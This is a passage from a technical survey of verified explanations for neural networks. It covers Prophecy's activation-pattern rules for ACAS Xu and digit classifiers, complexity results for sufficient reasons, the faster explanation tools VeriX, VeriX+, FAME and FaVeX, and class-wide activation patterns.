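Their main test used one of the 45 networks on which Katz and colleagues had tried Reluplex. The networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The chosen network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes as input the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

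Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 inputs with known labels, and learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. They looked most closely at a pattern in the fifth layer that predicts "clear of conflict" and has a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. After two refinement steps, Reluplex proved a stricter version of the pattern, which constrains 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, in less than five minutes. The 28% support applies only to the learned pattern, and Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many inputs satisfy the proved version.

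Input properties covered far fewer inputs. By adding the states of earlier neurons to the fifth-layer pattern, the researchers obtained 3,600 input properties and proved them in about a minute each. Together they covered 5,532 known inputs, about one and a half per property, so a complete description of the advisory in this form would be far too long to read.

### Patterns as intermediate steps in a proof

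Engineers usually want to prove a requirement of the form "if the input is in range A, the network gives advisory B". A layer pattern σ can divide this task into two smaller ones:

A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B

The first task involves only the network up to the pattern's layer. Once the second task is complete, engineers can reuse its result for other requirements with the same advisory.

Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern used in this way an interpolant. In logic, an interpolant is a formula that follows from one set of constraints, contradicts another and uses only variables that both sets share. Here, the first set describes range A and the early layers, the second describes the later layers and any advisory except B, and the shared variables describe the neurons in between. Programs normally extract an interpolant from a finished proof, as some explanation methods of 2025 and 2026 do, but Gopinath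 and colleagues get the pattern from data and use it to help find the proof.

The study tested three requirements, all with "clear of conflict" as the advisory:

| Distance to the other aircraft | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| more than 55,947 feet | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 12,000 to 62,000 feet | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 36,000 to 60,760 feet | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

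For the first requirement, all 195 known inputs in the range satisfied the fifth-layer pattern. Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that the stricter pattern guarantees the advisory and 2 minutes to prove that every input in the range satisfies the pattern.

The other two proofs were less straightforward because the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the known inputs in their ranges. So the researchers proved the advisory separately for each combination of neuron states they had observed up to layer 5, and then for the rest of the range. They ran these proofs in parallel and reported the longest time for the second stage, so the total computation may not have fallen.

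The times also depend on Reluplex, which newer verifiers have replaced. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 186 ACAS Xu queries whose original solution times ranged from seconds to days. The verifiers in the competition had 116 seconds for each query. It would take a new comparison to find out whether dividing a proof still saves time with these verifiers.

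### From hidden neurons back to conditions on inputs

Even an input property is hard to read when it has 250 inequalities that each combine all five inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore looked for a box inside the region, with one interval for each input. An inequality holds throughout the box if it holds at the worst corner, so their program replaces each input with its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its weight. It then uses linear programming to maximize the sum of the interval widths.

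For the triangle in the example network, the inequalities become

lo1 − hi2 > 0 and hi1 + hi2 ≤ 0

where lo and hi are the limits of each interval. One optimal box has x1 between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between −1 and −0.5. Another has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 fixed at −1. The widths add up to 1 in both cases, but the first box has an area of 0.25 and the second is only a line. To get more useful boxes, Gopinath and colleagues required each one to contain as many known inputs as possible. Even so, 18 of the 20 boxes they list for proved ACAS Xu patterns restrict at least one input to a single value.

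They also searched for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a pattern, and thus the decision. Such a set can be longer than an abductive explanation of the same decision. At (0.5, −0.6), for example, x2 = −0.6 is enough to guarantee class 1, but guaranteeing the pattern "N11 on and N12 off" requires both values, because N12 turns on when x1 rises above 0.6.

Domain experts confirmed rules from both methods, including these three:

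| Condition | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 | 48,608 |
| Direction of the other aircraft (radians) | 1.68 to 2.51 | −3.14 to −0.31 | −3.14 |
| Its heading relative to one's own (radians) | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 | −2.83 |
| Own speed | 414 to 507 | 100 to 571 | any |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 300 | 0 to 150 | any |
| Advisory | clear of conflict | strong left | clear of conflict |

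The third rule makes intuitive sense. The other aircraft is far behind and flying in nearly the opposite direction, so the two are moving apart whatever their speeds.

The experts' approval is evidence that the advisories are reasonable, but not that the network always follows the rules. The first two rules come from boxes, which Gopinath and colleagues computed both for proved patterns and for common patterns whose proofs had not finished after 12 hours. They do not say which kind of pattern these two rules came from. The third rule is a minimal set of values that guarantees a pattern in the second layer, but they report no separate proof that this pattern guarantees the advisory.

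### Patterns for handwritten digits

Images have many more inputs, but the digit network in the study was small, with ten layers of ten neurons. Half of the 22 input properties covered 19 images or fewer. One for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single image, while one for the digit 6 fixed 11 neurons and covered 3,904 images.

Six of the eight layer patterns covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images each. The other two reportedly covered more than 18,000 each, but the training set has only 60,000 images, about 6,000 per digit. Unless the network made a huge number of errors, these two figures must be wrong.

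When a proof failed, the verifier's counterexample was often close to a real image but classified as a different digit, which makes it a potential adversarial example. Gopinath and colleagues also generated new images from the boxes. Images from an input property looked much like the original, while those from a layer property showed the same digit in several styles of handwriting. In one case, they built a box around a 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2. The network makes the same error on every image in that box, so developers could examine these images or use them for retraining.

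### Thresholds and the proofs of the 2025 tool

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues released an automated version of Prophecy that also learns numerical thresholds for neurons. Thresholds can make a rule shorter and more general. In the example network, "N11 > 4/7" guarantees class 1, while "N11 on" does not. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 − x2 > 4/7 implies x2 < (3/7)·x1, which is exactly the region of class 1. The single condition "N11 > 4/7" covers 46% of the box, compared with 25% for "N11 on and N12 off".

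For its proofs, the new version uses Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It selects the rule with the highest support for a class and makes up to three attempts:

1. It computes the smallest intervals that contain all the training inputs that satisfy the rule, and does the same for their neuron values in the chosen layer. Marabou then tries to prove the class for every input that stays within both sets of intervals.
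2. If this fails, the tool fixes the neurons in the layer at their values for one of these training inputs.
3. If this fails too, it fixes the input itself at that training input.

The third attempt always succeeds, but it proves only what running the network on that input would show. The first attempt can also cover much less than the rule. In the five-input illustration, only (0, −1) and (1, −1) satisfy "N11 on and N12 off", so the intervals would fix x2 at −1. The proof would then cover only a line, although the rule covers a triangle and is correct everywhere in it. Readers told that Prophecy has proved a rule therefore need to know which attempt succeeded and how wide the intervals were.

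Gopinath and colleagues tried this on another digit network. A rule for the digit 5, with 12 threshold conditions, passed on the first attempt after 15 seconds. It covers 78% of the relevant test images. However, the rule applies to a ten-neuron layer that appears to produce the scores for the ten digits. It requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and those for eight other digits below 1,779, so only the comparison with 9 needs proof. In 2019 they had called this kind of rule uninteresting because it describes the result rather than the reasons for it.

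A rule for the digit 2 used the previous layer, which has 32 neurons, and was harder to prove. In about 20 minutes, Marabou proved that the network never classifies inputs within the intervals as any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

### Rules checked only on data

Prophecy's users can skip the proof and test a rule on new data instead, though testing cannot prove that the rule has no exceptions. They measure the rule's precision, as with Anchor's rules, and its recall, which is the share of inputs with the predicted outcome that satisfy the rule.

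The 2019 study used unproved patterns to speed up a larger digit network. If an image satisfied a pattern at an intermediate layer, the program returned that pattern's digit and skipped the remaining layers. With patterns that were at least 98% accurate on validation images, this reduced computing time by 22% but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Errors rose from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images, whereas proved patterns would not have added any.

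Patterns can also help developers correct a network. *NNrepair* (2021) describes a method that looks for the weights most likely to be causing errors and uses a solver to calculate small changes to them. The method changes only one layer and uses Prophecy's patterns as the specification of correct behaviour. It produces a set of networks, each better at recognising particular classes.

Another application is to warn users of errors while a network is running. Prophecy learns rules for correct and incorrect decisions at several layers, and the majority determines whether to trust a new decision. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other monitoring tools; two of the four researchers had also developed Prophecy. On a score where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means random ones, Prophecy averaged 0.31 across 29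 networks for tabular data, and the other tools averaged 0.33 and 0.41.

On an image network, Prophecy detected 91 of 1,860 errors and scored only 0.06. The researchers thought this was because the data it had learned its rules from contained few errors. After they balanced the data, it detected 1,511 of 2,043 errors and its score rose to 0.50, but almost half of its warnings were false alarms.

Instead of a class, a rule can predict a feature that people recognise, such as a shadow on a runway. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) adapted Prophecy to find such rules for handwritten digits. The best rule for each feature had an average precision of 99.6% and recall of 60% on test images, but contained 23 conditions on average. In the original study of runway images, the rules averaged only 3.5 conditions, but their precision was 77%, and the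 rule for runways without skid marks was never right on the test images.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) covers more images by using "or" to join the ten highest-recall rules for each feature. An image can satisfy only one path in a decision tree, so the combined recall is the sum of the individual recalls. On the digit test images, recall increased by 25.76% and precision fell by 0.89%. Ten rules with 23 conditions each would contain 230 conditions, which makes the combination more useful for labelling images than for explaining them.

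For the 2025 tool paper, Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They used a layer with 263,168 values per image to look for rules that predict whether CLIP will correctly tell a car from a truck. The rule for correct decisions has six conditions. It fits 277 of the 300 training images that CLIP got right and none of the 48 it got wrong. The reported percentages imply that the rule also fits 103 of the 149 test images, and that CLIP was right on 69 of these, or 67%. CLIP was right on the same percentage of all the test images (100 of 149). On new images, the rule is therefore no better than assuming that CLIP is always right, although Gopinath and colleagues wrote that the rules show potential. With so many values and only 348 training images, a tree can easily find conditions that separate the training images by chance.

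## 2020 to 2026: why short explanations are hard to find and how the search got faster

While Gopinath and colleagues worked with hidden neurons, other researchers kept explaining decisions by fixing input features. In 2019, these explanations were long and slow to compute, even for networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons. Complexity theory shows that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Most of the faster methods either weaken the guarantee, so that it covers only small changes to the features that are not fixed, or replace slow solver calls with faster calculations.

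### Three kinds of sufficient reason

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason. They differ in the values that the features outside the fixed set can take:

- baseline: one particular set of replacement values, such as an all-black image
- probabilistic: random values, where the class has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability
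- robust: every value in a stated range, where the class must never change

For the input (1, −1) of the example network, x1 = 1 is a baseline sufficient reason if the replacement value for x2 is 0, because (1, 0) gets class 1. If x2 is random, x1 = 1 gives class 1 with 71% probability. x1 = 1 is not a robust sufficient reason, because (1, 1) gets class 2. The abductive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues are robust sufficient reasons.

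### Why a smallest set is hard to find

With a baseline, a single run of the network can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision. Finding a sufficient reason with at most k features is harder, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Bassan and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a reason exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

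For robust sufficient reasons, even checking one candidate is hard, because it takes a verifier. Finding one means asking whether there is a set of features such that, for all values of the other features, the predicted class stays the same. Problems of this form belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, and Bassan and colleagues prove that this one is among the hardest of them (Σ₂ᴾ-complete). Even if a verifier answered every query instantly, there would be no known fast way to choose the set. The probabilistic version is also harder than NP, as far as anyone knows, because checking a candidate means calculating what share of the inputs keep the predicted class.

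Barceló and colleagues (2020) and Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) had already proved results of this kind for models with yes/no inputs. Bassan and colleagues extended them to continuous inputs, such as ages or pixel values, which can take infinitely many values. The procedure in their proof guesses which neurons are on or off instead of guessing an input, which leaves a linear problem that standard algorithms solve quickly.

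Finding a set that is only approximately the smallest is also hard in the worst case. For baseline and probabilistic reasons, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set at most n^(1−a) times as long as the smallest, for any a > 0. Fixing all n features gives a set at most n times as long as the smallest, so a fast algorithm could guarantee hardly anything better than this trivial answer. For robust reasons, the factor is n^(1/2−a), or nearly the square root of n, and the problem is again as hard as any in Σ₂ᴾ.

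These theorems describe the worst case as n grows, not how long a program will take on a particular network. Ignatiev and colleagues did find smallest explanations for many small networks.

### What the theorems mean for minimal explanations

The theorems concern smallest explanations. The deletion loop instead finds a minimal one, without searching through the 2ⁿ subsets. Each of its verifier calls can still take exponential time, but these calls get faster as verifiers improve.

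However, a minimal explanation can be far longer than the smallest one. Suppose a model has 100 yes/no features and outputs 1 if x1 is true, or if all of the other 99 are true. When all 100 are true, x1 alone guarantees the output. But a loop that tests x1 first will free it, because the other 99 features are still fixed, and must then keep all 99.

The loop is also less reliable for baseline reasons, because freeing more features can remove a counterexample. For example, suppose the input (1, 0.2) gets class 1 and the baseline is (0, −0.1). If both features take their baseline values, the class is still 1, so no feature needs fixing. But if only x1 takes its baseline value, the input becomes (0, 0.2), which gets class 2, so the loop would keep x1 even though the empty set is sufficient.

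### Unrealistic inputs and the choice of a radius

Bassan and colleagues describe unrealistic inputs as a major problem for methods that keep some features of an input and replace the rest. The mixed inputs can be very different from the training data, so the network's behaviour on them is a poor guide to whether the kept features are sufficient in practice.

A common approach is to limit how much the free features may change. The definition of a sufficient set then covers only inputs with |xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ ε for every free feature j, where ε is the perturbation radius.

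At (1, −1) with ε = 0.5, x1 can range from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −1 to −0.5. All these inputs satisfy x2 < 0, which guarantees class 1, so no feature needs fixing and the explanation is empty. Over the whole box, x2 has to stay at −1. Between these two cases, the answer changes twice:

| Radius ε | What has to stay fixed at (1, −1) |
|---|---|
| below 1 | nothing |
| from 1 to just below 10/7 | either x1 or x2 |
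| 10/7 or more | x2 |

At a radius of 1, changing both features can reach the tie at (0, 0), so one has to stay fixed. If x1 stays at 1, the class stays the same until x2 rises to 3/7, a distance of 10/7.

The empty explanation is correct, but it shows only that the decision is robust, not which features matter more. If the radius is too large, few features can be free, so the explanation becomes long. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022; a different group from the one behind tree regularization) demonstrates both effects on an image of a 0. The explanation is empty when each pixel can change by only 1% of the brightness range, and it grows as the radius increases to 5%, 10% and 100%. The paper suggests colouring each pixel by the largest radius at which it can be free, so that users can pick the radius that suits their purpose.

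A radius shortens the explanation by weakening its guarantee. At 5%, a free black pixel can become very dark grey but not white. If an explanation fixes 180 of 784 pixels at this radius, the other 604 may still be important, because changing them by more than 5% could change the class. The objection about unrealistic inputs also still partly applies, because the free pixels vary independently. Most of the permitted images therefore contain faint noise, while a realistic change such as a thicker pen stroke falls outside the radius. Bassan and colleagues chose a different remedy and trained the network on mixed inputs.

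### Why the order of the features matters

In the middle row of the table, one decision has two explanations. With ε = 1, a loop that tests x1 first frees x1 and keeps x2 = −1, while a loop that tests x2 first frees x2 and keeps x1 = 1. Both explanations are minimal, and they share no features.

Papers often call the freed features "irrelevant", which is misleading because either feature could get this label depending on the order. A feature being free means only that the fixed features are enough without it. The order also affects the length of the explanation, as the example with 100 features shows. No fast method can always find the best order, because that would amount to finding a smallest explanation, so the programs use rules of thumb to choose the order.

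### VeriX: testing the least sensitive pixels first

VeriX, the program by Wu and colleagues, runs the deletion loop within a radius and uses the verifier Marabou for each check. It first replaces one feature at a time with zero, or with the value at the opposite end of its range, and records how much the score of the predicted class falls. The loop then tests the features from the least to the most sensitive. This order is meant to free many features before the loop reaches the important ones. At (1, −1), setting x1 to zero lowers y1 from 1 to 0.5, and setting x2 to zero lowers it to 0.3, so VeriX would test x1 first.

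For digits and a radius of 5%, the sensitivity order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average and took 175 seconds, compared with 294 pixels and 157 seconds for a random order. For traffic signs and a radius of 0.5%, the difference was much smaller (357 pixels compared with 384), and each explanation took about 14 minutes. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a shorter explanation.

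Every pixel that VeriX keeps after a completed check comes with a counterexample, an image within the radius that the network classifies differently. Users can see from it which misclassification the pixel helps prevent. In an image of a 1, for instance, some of the kept pixels lie in the black background, where they rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

The method also works for numerical outputs, if the explanation only has to keep the output within a tolerance δ. Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, using pictures from a camera on its wing. The explanations included the painted lines and, in some pictures, an empty area at the bottom. The researchers think the network needs this area to detect where there is no line.

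The VeriX paper's comparison with Anchor is harder to interpret. It kept the pixels that Anchor had selected and replaced the others with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, the predicted class had stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. The same table lists 100% for VeriX, but that figure covers changes within a small radius, not replaced backgrounds. The result shows that Anchor's explanations are unreliable under large changes, but it does not show that VeriX's would be reliable under them.

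The networks behind these averages had only 20 ReLU neurons. To explain larger ones, Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier with bound propagation alone, without splitting the problem into cases. This method can prove that a pixel is safe to free, but it is often inconclusive, and VeriX then keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanations are still correct but no longer minimal. On the small digit network, their average length rose from 181 to 331 pixels. The largest network had 106,416 ReLU neurons, and an explanation took almost two and a half hours.

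### VeriX+: a better order and fewer queries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved VeriX in three ways.

The new order takes the radius into account. For each feature, the program lets only that feature vary within the radius and uses bound propagation to compute the lowest possible score of the predicted class. Features that leave this score high come first.

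VeriX+ also tests features in batches. It splits the ordered list in half and uses the verifier to check whether it can free the entire first half. If so, it frees those features together, and otherwise it splits that half again. If a list has 1,024 features and only the last needs fixing, this takes 20 queries instead of 1,024. If every feature needs fixing, it takes about 1,500 queries, so batches can slow the search down. VeriX+ finds the same explanation as the one-by-one loop would with the same order.

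The third change is that VeriX+ tests the rival class with the highest score first. Each check has to rule out every rival class, but a counterexample is most likely to belong to that one, and finding it makes the other queries unnecessary.

The table shows averages at a radius of 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs and photographs. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at many places in an image. All six networks have 20 ReLU neurons.

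| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

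The new order makes the explanations shorter, and the batches account for most of the time saved. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tests both halves of a set before splitting either. With the old order, QuickXplain shortened the explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the new order, it removed only 0.2 pixels on average and took 196 seconds instead of 150.

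The length of an explanation can help identify incorrect decisions, even if nobody can make sense of the pixels in it. On the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for incorrect ones. A simple classifier that used this length and the network's confidence recognised whether a decision was correct for 82% of digits and 73% of traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

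### Simplifying the problem before calling the solver

Many queries don't need a full solver. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) return to the original explanations, whose free features can take any value in their range. Before each solver call, their program uses interval arithmetic to compute the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

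At (1, −1), the program first tries freeing x1 while keeping x2 = −1. N11 then lies between 1 and 2, and N12 is off. N21 lies between 0.5 and 1, N22 is off, and y1 is at least 0.5. These intervals are enough to prove class 1, so the program leaves x1 free without calling the solver. When it tries freeing x2 as well, the intervals allow y1 to be as low as −0.2, so the program has to call the solver.

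Even inconclusive intervals can simplify the solver's problem by showing that some neurons need no 0/1 switch. Gomes and colleagues report that this combination reduced the time by up to 89% compared with the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, and that it helped most on larger networks. The explanations remain minimal because the solver still settles every query that the intervals leave open.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a program that builds a smaller, abstract network whose outputs are ranges that always contain the original network's outputs. Any explanation sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the ranges are too wide to free a feature, the program refines the abstract network by restoring some of the detail, then tries again.

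Suppose the abstract version of the example network replaces N12 with the whole range from 0 to 2. For x2 = −1, N11 is at least 1, so the sum for N21 is at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·2 = 0.1 and the sum for N22 is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·2 = −0.3. The abstract network therefore proves that x2 = −1 is enough. It is too coarse for the input (1, −0.2), because N11 can be as low as 0.2 when x2 = −0.2, and the sum for N21 could then be −0.3. The program would have to keep both features until it restored N12, and could then free x1.

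The explanation shrinks as the network grows back to its original size, and users can stop once it is short enough. In the experiments, this produced much smaller explanations in less time than existing verification-based methods. Faster methods that provide no proofs made insufficient selections in most cases.

### FAME: freeing many features without an order

Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. *FAME* avoids this problem by choosing a whole batch of features to free at once. The batch can't simply include every feature that passes when tested separately. For example, at (1, −1) with a radius of 1, x1 and x2 each pass alone, but freeing both allows the tie at (0, 0).

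FAME therefore adds up the effects of the features. For each rival class i, bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far the rival's score can exceed the predicted one. This limit consists of a starting value bᵢ and a cost cᵢⱼ for each free feature j. Freeing a set A is safe if

bᵢ + Σ_{j in A} cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i

Choosing the largest such set is like packing as many items as possible into a knapsack, with −bᵢ as the capacity. The paper gives an example with two rivals and three features:

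| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (capacity 10) | Cost for rival 2 (capacity 20) | Largest share of a capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program starts with C, the feature whose largest share is lowest. It can then add A, since the totals of 5 and 11 are within the capacities. Adding B would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, so B stays fixed.

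FAME would overestimate each feature's effect if it assumed that every feature could change at once. It therefore first assumes that at most m features change, which gives tighter bounds, and frees no more than m. It then recalculates the effects with these features free and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time, still with bound propagation. VeriX+ can then finish the search with a complete verifier.

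On the convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds to produce explanations averaging 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and its explanations averaged 338 pixels. Running VeriX+ on FAME's explanations raised the total time to 138 seconds without making them any shorter. Nearly all of that time was spent proving that they were already minimal.

The evidence that FAME gives shorter explanations is weaker. With the final VeriX+ step, the average explanation shrank from 280 to 224 pixels on the fully connected digit network but grew from 313 to 333 on the fully connected traffic-sign network. The 280-pixel baseline is also in doubt, because the VeriX+ paper reports only 180 pixels for the same digit network and radius, which is shorter than FAME's 224.

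The largest test used a network for photographs. It had five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and VeriX+ could not handle it. The radius was 2/255, or about 0.8% of the brightness range. A single round freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in 32 minutes. However, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, even though the last step can only free more. Depending on which number is right, the explanations fix about 550 or 780 pixels.

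### FaVeX: separating important pixels from undecided ones

On large networks, a complete verifier runs out of time on most of the difficult queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tests ordinary explanations on a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the largest in the paper. With a radius of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a limit of 60 seconds per query, the search took four hours per image. It kept 452 of 784 pixels on average, all because of timeouts. The explanations were correct but did not show which pixels mattered.

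FaVeX sorts features into those it can free, those with a counterexample, and those the verifier could not decide. Undecided features remain part of the explanation, but later queries allow them to move too, which gives the verifier a larger region to search for counterexamples. On the same three digits, FaVeX kept 457 pixels on average, 207 with a counterexample and 249 undecided, and took 74 minutes. The pixels with counterexamples covered a smaller part of the image, and in one case they pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

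The guarantee holds if all 457 pixels stay fixed. Whether the 207 are all necessary is less certain, because their counterexamples may depend on changing undecided pixels that the explanation holds fixed. This happens in the paper's example with nine features. The ordinary search proves that it can free the eighth feature and keeps three others. FaVeX finds a counterexample for the eighth feature in which an undecided feature also changes, and it keeps four features in the end.

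FaVeX also saves time in three ways:

- It tests features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but switches to testing them one by one after the first failure on a single feature.
- It reuses the on/off cases into which the verifier split the previous query.
- It starts each search for a counterexample from the closest miss of the previous search, and moves only the newly freed feature. This searches a thin slice of the permitted region instead of all of it.

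On a network with 100 ReLU neurons that classifies photographs, testing pixels one by one took 468 seconds per image, testing them in batches took 198 seconds, and FaVeX took 14. All three methods kept 204 pixels on average. Most of the improvement came from searching the thin slice, and the other two ideas helped less consistently. On the largest digit network, reusing the cases made almost no difference, and using batches throughout was slower than testing one pixel at a time because so many pixels had to stay fixed.

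De Palma and colleagues also compared feature orders, holding everything else equal. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU neurons, VeriX's sensitivity order kept 737 pixels, the VeriX+ order kept 357, and their own best order kept 352. Their order uses the gap between the predicted class's score and its closest rival's, instead of the predicted class's score alone. The verifier has to prove that this gap stays above zero, but using it to order features makes little practical difference. On the largest digit network, the VeriX+ order kept 429 pixels and theirs kept 457.

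### How large a network can be

De Palma and colleagues note that earlier methods could compute minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. The explanations in their own experiments with 100 neurons were probably close to minimal, because different search methods gave explanations of almost exactly the same length, which suggests that few queries timed out.

Much larger networks can be explained correctly if the explanations are allowed to be longer than necessary. The network with 230,000 ReLU neurons has about 17 million weights and biases, and FaVeX takes between one and two hours per image. The network's developers trained it specifically to make its robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain. De Palma and colleagues call such networks small compared with those in many real applications, and they expect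 that explaining other architectures will require better verifiers.

Explanations can also be too long to understand easily, however quickly a program finds them. On photographs, FaVeX fixed an average of 733 of the 1,024 pixels, even though the others could change by only 6% of the brightness range. A person reading such an explanation would have to make sense of almost three quarters of the image.

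## 2022 to 2026: activation patterns shared by a whole class

Limiting an explanation to a small perturbation radius around one input makes it easier to prove, but the explanation then rarely covers any other real input. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured this on a standard set of handwritten digits. The largest radius for these networks in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, but even the two most similar images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. A much larger radius would not work, because it can include images that the network misclassifies. In one case, changing each pixel of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 makes the network classify it as an 8, while the nearest test image of a 1 differs from the training image by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel.

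Geng and colleagues therefore used the on/off states of hidden neurons instead of the distance between images. Two images of the digit 1 can differ in many pixels and still turn mostly the same hidden neurons on and off. A class pattern lists the neuron states that most inputs of a class share. The region it covers contains every input with those states, however far that input is from any known image.

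### Mining a pattern for each class

Prophecy learns several patterns per class, each from a single layer. Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class across all hidden layers, and find it by counting:

1. Run every training image of the class through the network, and count how often each hidden neuron is on.
2. Require a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a share δ of these images.
3. Require it to be off if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them.
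4. Leave all other neurons free.

The relaxation factor δ has to be above 0.5. Lowering it adds conditions, because more neurons reach the required level of agreement.

Suppose the known inputs of class 1 in the example network are spread evenly over that class's part of the box. N11 and N21 are on for all of them, N22 is off for all of them, and N12 is on for 59%. With δ = 1, the class pattern is "N11 on, N21 on, N22 off", which covers all of class 1. With δ = 0.55, the pattern also requires N12 to be on, so it excludes the 41% of class 1 where N12 is off.

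The digit network shows the same trade-off. The last two columns add up the results for all ten digits.

| δ | Test images of a 0 that match the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other images that match it | Images that match their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
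| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

A tolerance of 1% excludes about a fifth of the zeros because δ applies to each neuron separately. The pattern for 0 has about 750 conditions, and each can exclude a different 1% of the training images. Geng and colleagues define a δ-relaxed pattern as one that at least a share δ of the class satisfies, so the counting method only approximates their definition.

Not all of the false matches are failures of the pattern, because the table sorts images by label, while a proof concerns the class the network predicts. Some of the falsely matched images look more like the predicted digit than the labelled one.

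### Proofs with and without a radius

The most far-reaching proof is for the digit 1 and δ = 0.99. The verifier Marabou proved that the network never assigns another digit to an image that satisfies the pattern. The proof has no radius, so it covers every such image, including noise. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives the 84% as a share of the whole dataset, but 959 images are less than 10% of the test set. Geng and colleagues report no such proof for the other nine digits.

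The pattern also makes the proof easier, because a neuron with a fixed state needs no case split. Without a pattern, Marabou searched within a radius of 0.2 around one image of a 1, found counterexamples for three of the nine other digits, and timed out on the rest. Adding the looser pattern, with δ = 1.00, let it rule out only two of the nine.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input could satisfy the patterns of two digits. They could construct such an input for every pair with δ = 1.00, but proved that none exists with δ = 0.99. For some pairs the proof was trivial, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

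Other proofs combine a pattern with a radius. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images for which the competition already had counterexamples, and restricted the check to nearby images that also satisfy the class pattern. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven cases at a radius of 0.05 and six at a radius of 0.3. The original counterexamples still exist, so the network is no more robust than before, but they violate the pattern and the proofs don't cover them.

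The same test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern existed for δ = 1.00. The table shows for how many of seven photographs Marabou could complete the proof.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Geng and colleagues emphasise that 0.12 is ten times the usual bound. However, each proof rules out only one of the nine rival classes. They report coverage only for digits, where the patterns with δ = 0.90 cover 8% of the test images. If coverage is similar for photographs, the larger radius applies to patterns that few real photographs satisfy.

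### Removing unnecessary neurons

A mined pattern includes every neuron on which the class agrees, even if the guarantee would hold without it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes three methods for finding minimal patterns, which are shorter and can cover more inputs.

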